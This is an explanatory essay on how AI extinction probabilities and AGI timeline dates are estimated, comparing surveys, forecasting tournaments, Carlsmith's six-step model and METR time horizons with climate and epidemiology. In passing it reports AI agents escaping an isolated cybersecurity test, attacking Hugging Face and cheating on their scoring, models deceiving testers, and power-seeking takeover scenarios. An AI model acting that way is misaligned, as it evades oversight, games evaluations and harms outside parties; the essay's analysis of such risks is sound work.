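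The effect looks smaller if one counts respondents instead of comparing medians. DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which of four questions they answered. AI Impacts called the answers consistent, and they do consistently show that many researchers think the risk is substantial, but they don't estimate its size to within a factor of two.

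Researchers seem less worried in their answers to other questions. In the 2024 round, 46% said that powerful AI with badly set goals was a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 83% said so about AI spreading false information. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. It is a bit surprising that so few did, although someone can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

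Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the general question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers were far closer together than the human researchers' answers, but the agreement is probably weak evidence about the risk because the models' training data may well have included the published surveys. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

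### The tournament and the expert panel

The 3% and 0.38% medians come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which required far more effort from participants than a survey does. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI and other risks. Over several months, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another, with cash incentives for succeeding.

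The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters mostly failed to agree. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, including a quarter who gave almost zero. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimate was 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters.

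In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. One participant might imagine AI talking its way into control of critical systems, while another expected it to look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think these guesses deserve no more weight than anyone else's, although they would choose the superforecasters' numbers over the AI experts' if forced to.

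The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of its ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

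The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, whereas in 2022 their median probability of extinction was an eighth of the AI experts'. The two exercises used different people and took place almost four years apart, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that the groups agree more about a disaster only somewhat worse than ones that have already happened. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime alone to the FBI in 2025.

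"Catastrophe" can also mean something between these extremes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changed. Examples of such outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This 10% isn't directly comparable to the one from AI Impacts, which refers to the end of humanity, because a financial disaster could also count as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

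| Exercise | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
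| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Same | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow AI progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Carlsmith's six steps

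Newspapers often quote individuals instead. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several examples from that year. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

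People who give probabilities like these usually don't show how they reached them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did so in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided one route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The route involves AI systems that can plan, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best people at important tasks such as science or hacking.

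| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
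| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The first column multiplies out as

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The other two columns show how the result changes when the first five steps are all ten percentage points lower or higher and the last stays the same. Few people could say why step four should be 65% rather than 55% or 75%, but changes of this size make the highest product almost seven times the lowest. Subtracting 20 points from each of the five original estimates gives 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction.

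Changing only one step affects the total much less. Raising step three from 40% to 50%, for example, moves the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Random errors across the steps would partly cancel out. The bigger danger is that a person's general level of worry pushes their estimates in the same direction at every step. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals of about 0.1% and 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%, and adding only about eight percentage points to each of the first five steps would produce that increase.

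Splitting a scenario into steps can also produce a misleadingly low number. Someone who divides an almost certain event into ten steps, and cautiously gives each one 80%, will end up with 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the steps also gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith's 5% doesn't include the risk of people using AI to build a terrible weapon.

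His method makes it easier to find where people disagree. Two people whose estimates are 1% and 10% can compare their answers at each step, and might find that they differ on whether anyone would stop the systems at step five. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which of them is right about that step.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a theory that implies the number, or with judgement. They think human extinction from AI has no suitable past cases and no adequate theory, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement.

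People have proposed basing AI risk estimates on past cases, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. The result depends on which cases are counted. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as the number of times it has happened plus one, divided by the number of chances it has had plus two. If there have been 50 major new technologies and none has wiped out humanity, the rule gives the next one a 1/52 chance of doing so, or 1.9%. Counting 500 technologies lowers the chance to 0.2%. Someone who thinks AI is more like a new species than a new technology wouldn't use either count.

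A theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as physics does for large asteroid impacts, but AI has no similar theory. Some researchers have compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain, but this is relevant to when AI will be capable, not to whether people will lose control of it. Carlsmith's report gives careful theoretical arguments for each step, but they don't imply specific probabilities such as 65% or 40%.

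AI risk probabilities therefore rest almost entirely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that relying on judgement doesn't remove the need for cases or theory, and only lets the forecaster give a number without explaining how they got it. They don't mind academics or companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments using them to justify expensive restrictions, such as limits on publishing AI models, because they think a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people who bear the cost.

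They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join the forecasting community. In some circles, a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. These are plausible sources of bias, but they don't show how large it is.

The three routes can overlap. Sherwood and colleagues, for example, combined past climates, physics and judgement. Judgement about AI also draws on some evidence, such as experiments in which models deceive their testers, but this evidence narrows the answer less than the climate evidence does. It would be very hard to defend a climate sensitivity of 1°C or 10°C, whereas well-informed people defend AI risk probabilities as far apart as 0.1% and 50%.

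### Why state a number at all?

Defenders of forecasting point out that anyone who talks about the future is already making some kind of estimate, and that it is harder to hold someone to words like "negligible" and "serious" than to numbers. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates, described an example in 1964. His colleagues had agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. When he later asked what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

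With a number, people would have seen the disagreement immediately. Mistakes are also easier to spot in numbers. For example, researchers gave loss of control a higher median probability than all AI catastrophes together, and nobody would have noticed the error if both groups had written "a real concern" instead.

But people can still misunderstand one another when they use numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist. Stating a probability makes people more accountable for their forecasts without making them better informed. It is probably best to give the reasoning along with the number, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement.

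A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the probabilities are unreliable, they can't show that the risk is low either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented future. They had already argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable view about government, and it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. But someone who puts the burden of proof on whoever is building a dangerous technology will support restrictions, even if they are just as uncertain about the risk.

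Accounting for uncertainty in an estimate can raise it. Suppose someone estimates a risk at 0.4%, then decides that 0.04% and 4% are just as likely. The average of the three is about 1.5%, nearly four times the original estimate, because multiplying by ten adds much more than dividing by ten subtracts. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that bias inflates the estimates, the average should give more weight to 0.04%. Either way, unreliable estimates are no reason to act as though the risk were zero.

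### Disagreeing about the mechanism

Two climate scientists can use the same formula for climate sensitivity, 3.93/λ, and get 2°C and 5°C because one thinks λ is about 2.0 and the other thinks it is about 0.8. They agree on how clouds affect the answer, so a better measurement of how clouds respond to warming would bring their estimates closer together.

People who disagree about AI extinction often have different models of it, rather than different values for the same model. Carlsmith's scenario depends on AI systems seeking power. Someone else may expect companies and armies to gradually hand decisions to AI for fear of falling behind, without any single system seeking power. A third person may doubt that intelligence gives a machine much power over the physical world. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that experts dispute "both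 the structure of scenarios and the values of key parameters" for catastrophic AI risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament with an experiment on this kind of disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people in two groups, whose median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

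If the two groups had mainly disagreed about one measurable quantity, they should have been able to find a better question. They may instead agree on which quantity matters, but nobody can measure it by 2030, for instance because it concerns machines that don't exist yet. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but in practice, under either one, new evidence leaves both groups more or less where they were.

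Real incidents have the same problem, because people can interpret the same facts differently depending on which mechanism they expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs") reports that about 700 agents took part, mostly to find out how the test scored them and cheat on it. Someone who expects AI to seek power could see the attack as an early example, while someone who expects ordinary engineering failures could see a badly secured test that the company will now fix.

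### COVID-19 fatality estimates and p(doom)

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with early estimates of COVID-19's infection fatality rate. Those estimates were uncertain too, but epidemiologists had models connecting them to things hospitals could count. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its testers or how often a safety technique fails, but no model connects those measurements to a probability of extinction.

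Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus. A fatality rate of 0.9% predicts 90 deaths and a rate of 10% predicts 1,000, so within weeks one of the two estimates looks ridiculous. By contrast, a person with a p(doom) of 5% and a person with a p(doom) of 50% might expect exactly the same things to happen next year. By Bayes's rule,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if doom is coming) / P(evidence if it isn't).

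If the two probabilities on the right are equal, the fraction is 1 and the evidence does not change the estimate. The essay concludes that a p(doom) "tells you nothing" about the world, because no observation can correct it.

Comparing p(doom) with a pandemic's fatality rate is somewhat unfair, because the fatality rate is only one factor in the death toll. Its AI equivalent would be one of the steps in Carlsmith's estimate. The equivalent of p(doom) is an overall forecast of how many people the pandemic will kill, and British experts did badly at that even in April 2020. However, they had a known fatality rate to limit how wrong they could be, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

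Evidence can change p(doom), although the essay says it can't. For example, progress in AI bears directly on Carlsmith's first step, and someone who accepts his other numbers but now thinks that step is 95% likely should raise the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. However, evidence mostly bears on the early steps, while most of the disagreement is about the later ones. Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to drop the total and test narrower claims, such as whether a particular kind of training makes models deceptive. Those tests are valuable with or without a p(doom), though a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety would still have to guess the overall risk from the results.

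### Models of narrower harms

Some researchers have started to build mechanistic models of smaller disasters. AI-assisted cyberattack is the most developed case, because attacks already happen and security companies have recorded the steps involved. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025 and a set of cyberattack models that Steve Barrett and colleagues built with it. In simplified form, each model calculates

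expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers first use past incidents to estimate what each quantity would be without AI. Then they ask experts for a range for how much it would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on standard hacking tests. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to get a range for the damage.

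In an invented example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by 50%, the damage is multiplied by 1.5⁴, or about five, to reach $101 million. As with Carlsmith's steps, several modest changes in the same direction have a large combined effect. But with this kind of estimate, researchers can compare the starting figure with real losses and check some of the changes in experiments.

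Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling to identify what such models still lack. (Murray co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a hostile review.) One problem is that most models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack needs three steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. Modelling these connections properly takes a lot of extra information, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

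The models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so the workshop's participants suggested treating many of the results as lower bounds. Most of the models don't account for defenders adapting during an attack. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but nobody has an equivalent for loss of control, the danger behind most high AI risk probabilities.

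Few experts know both AI and the relevant field, and some teams have tried using language models to simulate such experts. This costs little, but it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. As in Kauk's results, close agreement between models may only reflect the text they were trained on.

The most serious gap is validation. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check a model against. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do than novices without it, and compare the difference with the figure used in the model. Such a trial can correct one input to a cyberattack model within months.

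## What are AI timeline dates based on?

People who forecast AI timeline dates have more measurements to start from than people who estimate AI risk, because researchers can test whether an AI system completes a task but can't measure how likely it is to cause human extinction. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Getting from those measurements to a year for AGI takes several more steps, most of which are judgements.

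### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed specialists on tasks in areas such as software engineering and machine learning. They defined each task's length as the time specialists typically took, then had AI systems attempt the same tasks.

AI systems tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the team could fit a curve to each system's results. The curve has the form

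P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so the time horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, for example, a system would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These are always human hours. The system itself might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

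Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The doubling time between two systems is the number of months between their releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Going from 4 to 110 minutes is 4.8 doublings in 25 months, or one about every 5.2 months.

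METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and still found a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, although it reused its old estimates for the earliest systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

Other researchers can check this part of a timeline by reproducing it from public data, which they couldn't do for a p(doom) of 5%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduces METR's chart this way and finds that the time a task takes people is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI systems, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

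### From two hours to a month

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend to a working month, which it counts as 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month in early 2029, after 46 months. If it doubles every four months, it reaches that length in June 2027, after 26 months.

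The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, counting from April 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the model's horizon at at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for tasks the model completes 80% of the time.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
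|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes at 50% success | 6.5 | June 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 4 hours at 80% success | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Each remaining doubling adds three months to the gap between the fast and slow dates. Continuing to a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 3.6 doublings and widen every gap by almost 11 months. The faster rate has fitted better so far, because an increase from 110 minutes to 16 hours in a year means doubling about every four months.

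All these dates assume that the trend continues, so they are conditional projections, like 2.9°C of warming under current policies. *The Customer Is the Builder* says this about its own dates. It also gives a range for them, calculated by repeating the fit 10,000 times with different selections of AI systems, but notes that the range doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

METR (2026) reported in February that the best systems were close to exhausting its tasks, and by May it considered its measurements of any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. So even the month-long horizon, which is far from AGI, was ten times longer than anything METR could measure well.

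### How long and how reliable?

Forecasters have to decide which horizon would count as AGI and what success rate to require. A 50% success rate may be too low, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. Mythos Preview's horizon is two doublings shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so requiring 80% delays the forecast date by 8 months at the fast rate or 14 months at the slow one.

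Requiring AI to succeed more reliably can move a timeline date back by years. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simple model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In this model, the length of task the system can complete 99% of the time is only about one-seventieth of the length it can complete 50% of the time. The 99% length has to double six times to reach the current 50% length, which takes between two and three and a half years.

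The task length is no easier to settle, because no measurement can determine which length is right for AGI. A month of programming is an arbitrary threshold, since people can work towards one goal for decades. Going from a month to a forty-year career of 80,000 hours takes another nine doublings, which adds three years at the fast rate and more than five at the slow one.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

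Ord also notes that a computer could score all of METR's original tasks automatically. AI companies have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so the horizon may have grown fastest on the kind of task that METR chose.

METR has begun to test this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When the systems had to design new tests of AI, for instance, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

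Naam compares the benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. In those records, AI systems could handle, with 80% success, tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. METR had expected them to be up to ten times as long, because someone who already knows a project works faster than the generally skilled people it timed.

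A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a date by about 20 months at the fast rate if the horizon for real work grew as quickly as the benchmark horizon. Naam argues that it grows much more slowly, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026. Those figures cover only four months at one company, and employees may give the systems harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. If Naam's 33-fold ratio is right, a system with a one-month horizon on METR's scale could reliably do only about five hours of OpenAI's work.

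### Will progress speed up or run short of inputs?

A straight extrapolation assumes a constant pace of progress, but AI that helps with AI research could increase it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to AI.

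This may now be the most influential measurement in AI forecasting, and outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

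Even if AI is speeding up research now, the effect may not compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. If an improvement of 10 points leads to another of 12, then 14.4, and so on, progress accelerates without further help. If the 10 points lead to 8, then 6.4, the improvements shrink and never add up to more than 50. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have kept the pace from doubling, but he considers it plausible that the shortage will matter later.

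The trend also depends on money. AI companies bought far more computing power each year while horizons were doubling. If each doubling requires the same percentage increase in inputs, halving the growth rate of inputs would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight months. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the one-month horizon would then arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Forecasting a date therefore requires guessing what investors, chip factories and power companies will do.

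### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts these judgements into a model. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development within about two years. One version of the model behind it assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together bring the total to

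D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The group argued for some acceleration on the grounds that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. But that doesn't imply that each doubling should be 10% shorter, or that the acceleration never stops.

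titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, aimed much of the criticism at this curve. The pseudonymous writer wants a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or a good record against existing data, before people make decisions based on it. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the article for errors and revised the model, which met some of the objections but, in titotal's view, left most of them standing. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it showed people where the dates came from and let them criticise it.

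Both positions are reasonable. Publishing the model's assumptions made titotal's critique possible, and most people who give a date for AGI don't publish theirs. The least bad model is preferable to the others, but all of them could still be too poor to rely on.

The group's dates have since moved a long way, first later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December and dated the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress. By April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI helps their staff.

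After METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, based on METR's guess that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030.

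Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the methods share a lot of evidence, including METR's report and figures from Anthropic and its staff. If the report and figures are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The three kinds of evidence on climate sensitivity overlap too, but they at least include evidence from ice ages and thermometer readings as well as models.

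It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a change this large shows that the earlier model only weakly constrained the answer. Other people drew different conclusions from the same report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also worries that some people are overreacting.

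### Asking people for a date

Other dates come from surveys of when people expect a milestone, rather than from extrapolation. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, some respondents were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called the full automation of labour, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

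An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps people who think about whole jobs remember more things that machines can't do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel in 2026 when AGI would arrive, meaning AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date suggests about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median date without the assumption would be later.

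| Milestone | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers that could replace human ones | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI that could automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
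| Machines better than people at every task | Researcher survey, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Machines better than people at every occupation | Researcher survey, 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |

Definitions explain only some of these differences. Automating all white-collar work is at least as hard as meeting the panel's definition of AGI, but the AI Futures forecasters think there is a substantial chance it will happen before 2028. They and the panel also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic, and its next answers may give earlier dates.

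### A trend and a physical law

Climate projections also go beyond what anyone has observed, but they rely on physical laws as well as fitted trends. The energy balance behind climate sensitivity will still hold at temperatures nobody has measured. Scientists disagree about the size of the cloud feedback, but they agree that energy is conserved. AI forecasters have no similar law that requires the time horizon to keep doubling, whether every four months or every seven.

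The mechanism behind AI timeline dates is partly known. More computing power and more reinforcement learning generally improve AI systems, especially on tasks that a computer can check. But nobody can derive a doubling time from this the way a climate scientist can calculate warming from a given forcing and feedback.

The best argument for trusting the trend is that it has lasted for several years, through many generations of AI systems from several companies. The main surprise has been that horizons grew faster than the seven-month rate implied. Trends can also last for decades without an underlying law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, so refusing to extrapolate that trend for lack of a theory would have led to badly wrong forecasts.

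This record makes it reasonable to expect a few more doublings, but it is weaker evidence for the ten or more that some definitions of AGI would require, because forecasters don't know what would end the trend. Epidemics also grow exponentially at first, but epidemiologists can use a compartment model to calculate when growth will give way to decline, and nobody has a comparable equation for when AI's trend will end.

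## Do the differences remain when all three fields are asked about catastrophe?

People usually compare p(doom) with climate sensitivity when they contrast AI with climate science, and with an infection fatality rate when they contrast it with epidemiology. The figures are answers to different kinds of question. How much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles is a narrow physical question with plenty of evidence. Whether AI will wipe out humanity depends on a chain of events that has never happened, and on what people do at each point. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have questions of that sort too, and their answers to them look much less like measurements.

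### Four dangers in one tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same people answered questions about several dangers, all in the same form. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The medians below come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and Hadshar's write-up of the AI results. "Experts" are specialists in the danger concerned.

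| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers kept the pathogen questions in this table out of the tournament's written debates because explaining how a disease could kill a tenth of humanity might help someone cause it. Participants answered them in a separate survey without giving reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final round, so the experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is the median of seven answers.

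Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about a natural pandemic catastrophe. The experts' median is twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons, almost four times for engineered pathogens and almost six times for AI. The gap is generally larger for risks with less history. Natural plagues have killed large shares of populations and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but no engineered pathogen or AI system has done anything comparable.

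AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have never caused human extinction, and AI no longer stands out when forecasters are asked about that outcome. The experts' median probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. AI still has the widest gap in percentage points because both groups gave it the highest probabilities.

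Some of the disagreement seems to come from the people rather than the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously. If that selection inflated the experts' AI figures, it probably inflated their figures for the other risks too.

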